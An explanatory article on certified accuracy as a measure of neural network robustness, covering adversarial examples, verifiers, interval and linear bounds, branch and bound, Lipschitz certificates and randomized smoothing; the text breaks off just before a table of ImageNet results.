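# Certified accuracy at a fixed radius as a measure of neural network robustness

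## Adversarial examples, local robustness and verifiers

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius measures how well a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, withstands small changes to its input. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the label. Papers on provably robust networks usually lead with this number, and leaderboards rank methods by it. The measure builds on earlier research into attacks on classifiers, and programs called verifiers supply the proofs.

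### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier takes an input x, such as the list of an image's pixel values, and computes a score for each possible class. It labels the input with the highest-scoring class. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits computes ten scores and labels an image "7" when the score for 7 is the highest. The margin over a rival class is the winning score minus the rival's score. The label changes only if some margin falls to zero or below, so we can check whether the label can change by finding how low the margins can go.

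An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, a group led by Battista Biggio showed that small malicious changes could defeat trained classifiers, and a group led by Christian Szegedy independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". The altered image can look identical to the original. Such perturbations rarely arise by chance, but they take little computation to find and can greatly increase a classifier's error. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it mislabelled 1.07% of the test images. When an attack could shift each pixel by up to a tenth of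 the range from black to white, the error rose to 81.68%.

### Distances between images

Researchers commonly scale pixel values from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest) and measure the size of a perturbation by a norm of the difference between the original and perturbed images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

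Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values (0.50, 0.50), and an attacker changes them to (0.47, 0.54). The values have changed by 0.03 and 0.04, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.04 and the ℓ2 distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

The ε-ball around an input x contains every input within distance ε of it:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The number ε is the radius. For a two-pixel image, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε that encloses the disc. At a corner of the square, both pixels have changed by ε, so the corner is about 1.41ε from the centre in straight-line distance. This distance grows with the number of pixels. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball is 28ε from the centre. Readers therefore need to know the norm to interpret a radius such as 0.1.

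### Local robustness

A classifier F is locally robust at x, for a radius ε, if it gives the same label to every input in the ε-ball around x. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write the condition in essentially this form:

for all x′ :  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε  ⇒  F(x′) = F(x)

The formula for local robustness does not include the correct label of x, so a classifier that labels an image of a cat as a dog throughout the ball is locally robust at that image. Certified accuracy therefore also requires the predicted label to be correct.

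For a very simple classifier one can check the condition by hand. Let a two-pixel image belong to class A or class B, and let the margin of A over B be

m(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.85

At (0.50, 0.50) the margin is 0.35, so the label is A. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can reduce the margin by at most 7ε, by lowering the first pixel by ε and raising the second by ε. The classifier is therefore locally robust at this image for every ε below 0.05. Under the ℓ2 norm, an attacker can reduce the margin by at most 5ε, so the classifier is locally robust for every ε below 0.07. This calculation is exact because the margin is a linear function of the pixels. No comparable formula exists for a neural network, because its margin is not linear.

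### Why surviving an attack proves little

The obvious substitute is to attack the classifier by searching the ε-ball for an input with a different label. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the image step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. If the search succeeds, the classifier is not locally robust at that input. If it fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one.

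For example, an attacker who only brightens both pixels equally in the two-pixel classifier, within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06, never gets the margin below 0.29 and might well conclude that the classifier is safe. But lowering the first pixel by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 brings the margin to −0.07, which flips the label.

Something similar happened repeatedly in published research. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers at ICLR 2018, a large machine learning conference. The designers had claimed, without proof, that these defences were robust even against attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the adversarial examples still existed but the attacker had no useful direction in which to search. Some defences,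 for example, passed the image through a filter that has no useful derivative and barely changes its input. The researchers ran the filter as usual when computing the scores, but treated its output as equal to its input when computing the gradient. With such techniques they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, at the radii the designers had chosen. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of them. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) mentions a defence that was broken after five days.

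Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, did hold up. The best-known version kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. But 47% is the share of images on which those particular attacks failed, and a better attack could lower it by an unknown amount. Accuracy under attack is therefore always an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and locally robust.

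Because an attacker needs only one successful method, a defender has to rule out every method, including those nobody has invented yet, and testing cannot do that. Wong and Kolter, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, both said they turned to proofs because one defence after another had been broken.

### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius in some norm, and tries to prove that the network is locally robust there. It returns one of three results. "Proved" means that every input in the ball has the same label. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, which is an input in the ball with a different label. "Unknown" means that the program found neither a proof nor a counterexample, often because it ran out of time.

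*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the task as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest margin of the correct class over any rival at any point in the ball. If this minimum is above zero, the classifier is locally robust. An attack computes margins at particular points, so the smallest margin it finds is an upper bound on the minimum. Many verifiers instead compute a lower bound. A positive lower bound proves robustness, and an attack that finds a negative margin disproves it. If the lower bound is negative and the attack finds only positive margins, robustness remains undecided.

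A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for an input at which the network is not locally robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample for every input. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a robust input however long it runs, which makes the network look less robust than it is. An unsound verifier can certify inputs that have adversarial examples, so the certified accuracy it reports is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy. The scoring of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, reflects this difference. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150.

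### The cost of exact answers

A sound and complete verifier can be too slow to use every time because of the units in most of these networks. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), so it passes a positive number through unchanged (the unit is active) and replaces a negative one with zero (it is inactive). If we fix which units are active, the network becomes linear, and standard linear programming quickly finds the smallest margin. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, and the worst input may lie in any of them.

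In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input in a given region leads a ReLU network to a given kind of output is NP-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time, so there is probably no efficient general method. Their proof had a gap, because a solution must also be short enough to write down, and the input vector they used as the solution might not be. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) closed the gap by using the list of active and inactive units instead. Searching for a counterexample to local robustness is a problem of this type. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), Wurm showed that proving robustness in an ℓ∞ ball is in co-NP, which means that there is always a short proof when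 a network is not robust, but there may not be one when it is.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and actual verification times vary widely. Katz and colleagues tested an experimental network for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Individual local robustness checks took from one second to about four hours. At one input point, the time rose from 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 to 14,560 seconds at a radius of 0.1.

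Verifiers now handle far larger networks, but they still leave some cases undecided. Ladner and colleagues describe a run of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, on six convolutional image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of 60,000 cases remained undecided. The undecided share ranged from 1.3% for the easiest network to 14.3% for the hardest.

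The alternative is an incomplete verifier, which uses less computation to find a more pessimistic bound on the margins. Li and colleagues point out that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact one would. In practice, researchers therefore choose between accepting longer running times and leaving more robust inputs uncertified.

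### Three kinds of certificate

Most published certificates come from one of three approaches. Bound propagation starts from the range of values each pixel can take within the ball and computes, layer by layer, bounds that contain every possible value of each unit, ending with the scores. The leading complete verifiers combine it with branch and bound, which splits an undecided case into subcases, such as one where a given ReLU is active and one where it is inactive.

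Lipschitz certificates use a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much the scores can change per unit change in the input. Dividing the margin by a suitable multiple of this constant gives a radius within which the label cannot change. If the network is built to have a known constant, certifying an input takes only one evaluation of the network.

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over many noisy copies of it, and derives a certified radius from how decisive the vote is. The guarantee holds with high probability, such as 99.9%, and applies to the voting classifier rather than to the underlying network.

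### The first proved error rates

The two groups already mentioned worked in parallel and were among the first to report a proved error bound over a whole test set. Both used MNIST with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units. It mislabelled 4.2% of the unperturbed test images, and they proved that no attack within the radius could raise the error above 35%, which corresponds to a certified accuracy of at least 65%. PGD reached an error of about 16%, so the true worst case lay between 16% and 35%. Wong and Kolter, whose method also worked for deeper networks, trained a small convolutional network with a clean error of 1.80%, a PGD error of 4.11% and a proved bound of 5.82%. The same method gave a bound of 100% for the ordinary network they had trained for comparison. Much of the difference between the 35% and 5.82% bounds probably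 came from the design of the networks, since Wong and Kolter's bound was 26% when they trained a network with the same single-hidden-layer design as Raghunathan and colleagues had used. Raghunathan and colleagues then applied each method to the other group's network. Their own method proved a bound of only 93% for the network with the 26% bound, and Wong and Kolter's method gave 99% for the network with the 35% bound, although PGD reached no more than 22% on either.

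## What certified accuracy counts

A verifier gives a result for one image at a time, and certified accuracy adds these results up over a test set. Take a classifier F, a radius ε in a stated norm, and n test images x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. Then

certified accuracy = (1/n) × the number of images xᵢ for which F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and the verifier returns "proved" at radius ε

Certified accuracy is the count divided by all n images, including those the classifier mislabels and those on which the verifier runs out of time. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) calls the same quantity provable adversarial accuracy, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) calls it verified robust accuracy.

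Some papers instead report certified error, which *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) defines as one minus certified accuracy. It is the share of images that the classifier mislabels or that lack a proof of robustness, so it is an upper bound on the error an attacker can cause. The name is slightly misleading, because an image can count towards certified error without any proof that the classifier fails on it. The proved bounds of 35% and 5.82% from the first two groups were certified errors.

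### Four accuracies in order

Three other accuracies use the same test set and denominator but a different condition. Robust accuracy counts the images that are correctly classified and locally robust, whether or not anyone can prove it. Accuracy under attack counts the correctly classified images for which a particular attack finds no counterexample. Clean accuracy counts all correctly classified images. They always stand in this order:

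certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

If the verifier is sound, every certified image is robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. A programming or rounding error in the verifier can violate this bound, and for probabilistic certificates the bound holds only with high probability.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any attack that stays inside the ball, because a robust image has no counterexample there. Even a weak attack therefore gives a valid upper bound, though a loose one.

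The last inequality holds by definition, since accuracy under attack counts only images that the classifier labels correctly to begin with.

The ordering also requires that all four numbers refer to the same network, images, norm and radius. The range of allowed pixel values must match too, because some verifiers check only the part of the ball where every pixel lies between 0 and 1. An attack that goes outside this range could find a misclassified input within the radius of a certified image without contradicting the proof.

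All four numbers are known for one early case, a small MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method and tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran a complete verifier on this network, and it settled all 10,000 test images. Clean accuracy was 98.11%, accuracy under a PGD attack was 95.89%, robust accuracy was 95.62%, and Wong and Kolter's incomplete verifier certified 94.18%. The attack therefore missed counterexamples for 27 images, and the incomplete verifier failed to certify 144 robust ones.

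### An example with ten images

Suppose a test set has ten images. The classifier labels eight correctly. Of these eight, seven survive an attack, six are truly robust, and the verifier certifies five. The classifier mislabels the other two images, but for one of them the verifier proves that the classifier assigns the same wrong label throughout the ball.

| Image | Label | Attack | Truly locally robust? | Verifier | Counts towards certified accuracy? |
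|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | correct | finds nothing | yes | proved | yes |
| 6 | correct | finds nothing | yes | unknown | no |
| 7 | correct | finds nothing | no | unknown | no |
| 8 | correct | finds a counterexample | no | refuted | no |
| 9 | wrong | not needed | yes | proved | no |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | no | unknown | no |

Clean accuracy is 80%, accuracy under attack 70%, robust accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 50%. Certified error is also 50%, although an attacker can cause an error on only four of the ten images.

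Images 9 and 10 do not count because the network misclassifies them, and images 7 and 8 do not count because they have counterexamples. Image 6 has no counterexample, but it still does not count because either the verifier's bound was too loose to show that the image is robust or the verifier ran out of time.

The researcher running the evaluation does not see the column for true robustness, so they cannot distinguish image 6 from image 7. Both survived the attack, and neither has a proof. The researcher knows only that robust accuracy lies between 50% and 70%. With enough time, a complete verifier would raise the lower bound by certifying image 6 and reduce the upper bound by finding the counterexample for image 7, which would close the gap.

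### Stable predictions and correct ones

The prediction for image 9 is stable but wrong. As Brau and colleagues point out, a program that certifies predictions in use cannot rule out such cases, because it does not have the true label. Counting the predictions that are both stable and correct therefore requires a labelled test set.

A large share of a network's predictions can be stable but wrong. Murray certified a network for HIGGS, a two-class data set from high-energy physics with 500,000 test cases. The certifier proved 82.88% of the predictions stable, regardless of whether they were correct. The network classified 71.91% of the cases correctly, and 62.69% were both provably stable and correct. About a fifth of all predictions were therefore provably stable but wrong, so reporting the share of stable predictions as certified accuracy would overstate it by 20 percentage points. On MNIST,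 where the network made few mistakes, the share of provably stable but wrong predictions was only 0.34%.

A related measure, conditional certified accuracy, is the share of certified predictions that are correct:

conditional certified accuracy = (number correct and certified) / (number certified)

The verifier certified six predictions in the ten-image example, and five of them (83%) were correct. For the HIGGS network, 76% of certified predictions were correct.

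Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, report both versions for networks that predict a number instead of a class. In one task, the network estimates how far a handwritten digit is rotated. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 10° of the true angle, and a (probabilistic) certificate guarantees that the prediction changes by less than 10° for any change to the input within a given ℓ2 radius. On 100 test images, one of their methods had a certified accuracy of 81% and a conditional certified accuracy of 99% at a radius of 0.05. At 0.15, its certified accuracy was 2% and its conditional certified accuracy was 100%, because it certified only two images and both predictions were correct. Another of their methods, which also used the gradient, had the same conditional certified accuracy at that radius but a certified accuracy of 95%.

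The conditional figure is still useful for a system that acts only on certified predictions and passes the rest to a person, since it estimates how often the system will be right when it acts. But it has to appear next to the share of inputs certified. The conditional figure can also rise as the radius grows, probably because the images that remain certified are easy ones. Ordinary certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius if the verifier is consistent, because a proof for a large ball also covers every smaller ball around the same image.

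### Interval bounds

The simplest way to obtain a certificate is to follow ranges of values through the network. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs and one ReLU:

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1

The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting this from 2 leaves y between 0 and 2. These three steps prove that y is never negative for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. In a real classifier, y would be the margin of the correct class over a rival, and the starting ranges would be the pixel values in an ℓ∞ ball. The lower bound on the margin would have to be strictly positive for every rival.

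The bound happens to be exact here, since y does reach 0 when both inputs are 1. With more units, interval bounds usually become loose. Add a second ReLU to the example and let the margin be

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives m ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is too low to certify the label. But the two ReLUs cannot both output 2, because one would need x₂ = 1 and the other x₂ = −1. The true minimum of m is 0.5, so the label is stable. The interval bound is too low because interval arithmetic keeps only a range for each unit and discards how the units depend on the same inputs.

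### Tighter linear bounds

Linear bounds keep some of this dependence. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −2 and 2, its output is never above the straight line z/2 + 1, which meets the ReLU's graph at both ends of the range. It is also never below 0 or below z. These three lines form a triangle around the graph. Applying the upper line to both ReLUs gives

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

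The terms in x₂ cancel, which does not happen with interval arithmetic, and the lower bound on the margin improves from −1.5 to −0.5. The bound is still negative, so the image remains uncertified. CROWN-family verifiers compute bounds of this kind for networks with many layers, and some also adjust the slopes of the lines for each image to make the final bound as tight as possible.

### Branch and bound

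Branch and bound removes the remaining looseness. In the example, it starts by splitting on the first ReLU:

- If it is inactive, its output is 0. The other ReLU outputs at most 2, so m ≥ 0.5 and this case is proved.
- If it is active, its output is exactly x₁ + x₂. With the linear bound for the other ReLU, the margin could still be as low as −0.5, so this case needs another split.
  - If the other ReLU is inactive, m = 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0.5.
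  - If it is active, m = 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5.

All the cases now have a positive lower bound, and together they cover every input, so the verifier returns "proved". If the network had not been robust, splitting would eventually have led to a counterexample.

Tjeng and colleagues express the same choice in a form that a standard optimisation program can solve. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, they introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require the output h to satisfy

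h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, these conditions describe the triangle of linear bounds, and the program is fast to solve but gives a looser answer.

If the verifier's bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative within the ball, the ReLU is stable and behaves as a linear function. Only unstable ReLUs can require a split, so a large network with few of them may be easier to verify than a small one with many. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of identical design, each with 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained with Wong and Kolter's method had on average 121 possibly unstable ReLUs per image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. The adversarially trained one had 546, and verification took 136 seconds.

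Programs combine these techniques, starting with those that need the least computation. Mao and colleagues first use interval bounds, then linear ones, and run a branch-and-bound verifier called MN-BaB only on images that are still uncertified. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) starts with a ten-step PGD attack, because a single counterexample rules out a proof. It then works on up to 2,000 subproblems at once, with a limit of 60 or 300 seconds per query. The method is complete in principle, but it can leave a query undecided when time runs out.

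### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz certificate replaces this search with one division. Suppose that the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, so that moving the input by a distance d moves the scores by at most L·d. The fastest way to reduce the margin is to lower the winning score and raise the rival by equal amounts, and in that case a movement of length L·d reduces the margin by √2·L·d. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

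certified radius = margin / (√2·L)

where the margin is the one over the closest rival. For a network with L = 1 and an image with a margin of 0.5, this is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.354. Now take three possible values of ε:

| ε | As a decimal | Certified at a margin of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | yes |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | yes |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | no |

If the label is correct, the image counts towards certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 and 72/255. It would need a margin of about 0.6 to count at 108/255. Interval and linear bounds are normally computed for one chosen ε, whereas this calculation gives a radius that determines whether the image is certified at any given ε.

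A small valid L is hard to find. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, and a ReLU has a constant of 1. This product is easy to compute but usually far too large for an ordinary network, because the inputs that one layer amplifies most are seldom those that the next layer amplifies most. Designers therefore often build every layer with a constant of at most 1 and train the network to produce large margins. Murray uses a refinement with a separate constant for the margin between each pair of classes, and the check takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop.

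The bound can still be loose. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, the certifier proved 46.1% of the predictions stable at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, and attacks changed another 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were undecided. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compared verifiers on the first 200 test images and found a plain Lipschitz bound consistently weaker than its own method, even for networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) found that the plain bound failed completely in its experiments on networks without such training.

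### Dependence on the verifier

Robust accuracy depends only on the network, test images, norm and radius, while certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and its time limit. Mao and colleagues show how much the verifier can matter by certifying the same two CIFAR-10 networks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with three methods of increasing precision. One network was trained with interval bounds alone, and the other with MTL-IBP, which mixes interval bounds with adversarial training.

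| Training | Certified with interval bounds | Certified with linear bounds | Certified with MN-BaB | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

With interval bounds as the verifier, the MTL-IBP network has very low certified accuracy, and the other network does clearly better. With MN-BaB, the MTL-IBP network does better. Each network has the same weights in every column, so the differences between columns come entirely from the verifier.

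The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be extreme for an adversarially trained network. Mao and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 for the same radius, and its clean accuracy was 88.67%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 72.41%, higher than that of any network they had trained for certification. They report that its certified accuracy was approximately 0%.

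That last figure comes from the first ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. If these images are treated as a random sample, the result is compatible at the 95% level with a certified accuracy of up to about 26% under the same time limit, which rules out anything near 72%. The network may still be robust, because the attacks found no counterexamples for most of the test set. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from close to zero to 72.41%, while that of the MTL-IBP network must be between 64.41% and 67.69%. These results therefore show that the MTL-IBP network has a far better guarantee, but not which network is more robust.

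Adversarial training does not always lead to a certified accuracy near zero either. Mao and colleagues report the same result, again from ten images, for an adversarially trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.1. That network kept an accuracy of 98.97% under attack. Tjeng and colleagues certified 92.79% for their much smaller adversarially trained network on the same data and at the same radius, with a time limit of 1,200 seconds. The size of the networks probably explains much of the difference. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) lists certified accuracies from 27% to 48.5% for five verifiers on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with an upper bound of 65%.

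### Dependence on the time limit

Xiao and colleagues define the measure by counting the images that a complete verifier can prove robust within a time limit. They note that a highly robust network can therefore score badly simply because verification is slow. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 99.17%. With an hour per image, the verifier proved robustness for 19 of the first 100 test images. They then trained a similar network with a penalty on large weights and set the smallest weights to zero, which left the verifier with a smaller problem. Clean accuracy fell to 98.99%, but certified accuracy rose to 89.13% even though the limit was two minutes per image.

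Robustness itself probably did not improve by 70 points. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification* aimed to make networks easier to verify, and it succeeded. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) had the same aim but used a different method. On one MNIST network at a radius of 0.2, that method reached a verified share of 46.3%, more than 20 times that of the next best training method, although accuracy under a PGD attack was comparable. Certified accuracy may therefore rise because a network is more robust, easier to verify, or both. Accuracy under a strong attack helps to distinguish these causes.

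The limits vary from paper to paper. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) allowed 600 seconds per image, while the earlier work it followed allowed 1,800. It also found that looser initial bounds worked better for purely adversarially trained networks, perhaps because they are faster to compute and leave time to examine more cases. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), α,β-CROWN had 120 seconds for each property to be proved and at most 10,000 subproblems, and it ran out of memory on some networks. Under these conditions, an incomplete verifier achieved a higher average certified accuracy than α,β-CROWN, although it took about two and a half times as long on CIFAR-10.

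A complete verifier with a time limit can miss proofs that an incomplete one finds. Tjeng and colleagues certified 69.2% of the MNIST test images for the network of Raghunathan and colleagues, up from 65.2% with an older, incomplete method. But the older method had certified 372 images on which the new verifier ran out of time. Since one sound proof is enough, accepting a proof from either verifier would have raised the figure to 72.9%. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) generalize this by trying a fast verifier first and a slower one only if necessary. On one MNIST network, the slower verifier alone certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes, partly because its calculations often failed to converge. The combination certified 36% in 72 minutes, against an upper bound of 48%.

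The choice of verifier matters much less when the network is easy to verify and the verifiers are strong. Mao and colleagues ran two leading branch-and-bound verifiers on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 2/255. Both certified the same 6,436 images and neither certified another 3,549, so they disagreed on only 15.

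## Certified accuracy of randomly smoothed classifiers

The certificates described so far analyse the network itself, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image. The proof uses only these predictions, so it works for a network of any size or design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* to certify a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with 1,000 classes. No other certified defence was feasible on full-size ImageNet images at the time. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

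However, nobody can compute the outcome of such a vote exactly, so the certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier is a statistical estimate. It depends on how many noisy copies the researchers draw.

### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to assign to the noisy image:

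g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is highest

If f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat", then g labels the photograph "cat", even if f labels the clean photograph "dog".

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 97, whereas the certified radii at this noise level are below 1.

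A network trained only on clean images tends to mislabel noisy copies of them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with the same level of noise. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one that cannot recognise noisy images rarely assigns a clear majority of the copies to one class, so the certified radii are small or zero.

### Why the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

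Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Suppose there are two classes, and f labels noisy copies of x as A with probability p_A, which is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

The proof looks for the base classifier that would make g most fragile:

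1. An attacker moves the image from x to x + δ. The noisy copies now form the same Gaussian cloud around a new centre, and g still returns A if f labels more than half of this new cloud as A.
2. All we know about f is that it labels a share p_A of the old cloud as A. In the worst case, the region labelled B lies wherever the move increases the density of the cloud the most.
3. The ratio of the new density to the old one at a point z is exp(δ·z/σ² + constant), which rises steadily in the direction of δ. The worst region for B is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, makes this step rigorous.
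4. Along any one direction, the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For A to have probability p_A in the old cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
5. Moving the centre a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to predict class A within a distance of 0.32 from x. At a distance of 0.2, class A still has a probability of at least 0.68.

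With more than two classes, the radius also depends on p_B, the probability of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Groups led by Mathias Lecuyer and Bai Li had already proved smaller radii for the same kind of classifier. This formula gives the largest radius that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone, because for any larger perturbation there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed label changes. The true radius for a particular network may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues constructed an example in which g returns the same label everywhere but the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

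### The CERTIFY procedure

The theorem requires p_A, which is out of reach for a neural network because it would involve averaging over all possible noise. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run f on each, and take the most common label as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
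3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count, with a failure probability of α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses new copies because reusing the first ones would inflate the count of a class that came first partly by luck. A wrong guess in the first step usually leads to an abstention, so it can lower certified accuracy but does not make the certificate unsound.

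The bound in the third step is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k votes out of n, it is the value of p at which the chance of getting k or more votes is exactly α. A smaller p would make the observed count too improbable. CERTIFY also assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival, which reduces the radius to the two-class formula. These are the results for a few possible counts at σ = 0.25:

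| Votes for the top class, out of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.499 | none (abstains) |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.06 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

With this many samples, estimation error reduces the certified radius only slightly in the middle of the range. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius is 0.316, compared with 0.320 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9. With 90 votes out of 100, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.775 and the radius is 0.19.

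### The cap set by the number of samples

The last row of the table is the best possible result. If all n samples agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), because a class with this probability would win all n votes with probability α. The certified radius can therefore never exceed

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

At α = 0.001, the cap rises very slowly with the number of samples:

| Samples n | Bound if all agree | Cap | Cap at σ = 0.25 |
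|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

At σ = 0.25 and the usual 100,000 samples, no image can count towards certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, even if g is perfectly robust there. Certifying that radius would take at least 218,000 samples, all classified the same way.

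The cap explains the shape of the published curves. As the radius grows, certified accuracy falls gradually and then drops suddenly to zero. Every image with a unanimous vote has the same certified radius, whatever its true radius, so all of these images stop counting at the same point. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show the effect, with each row a different smoothed classifier:

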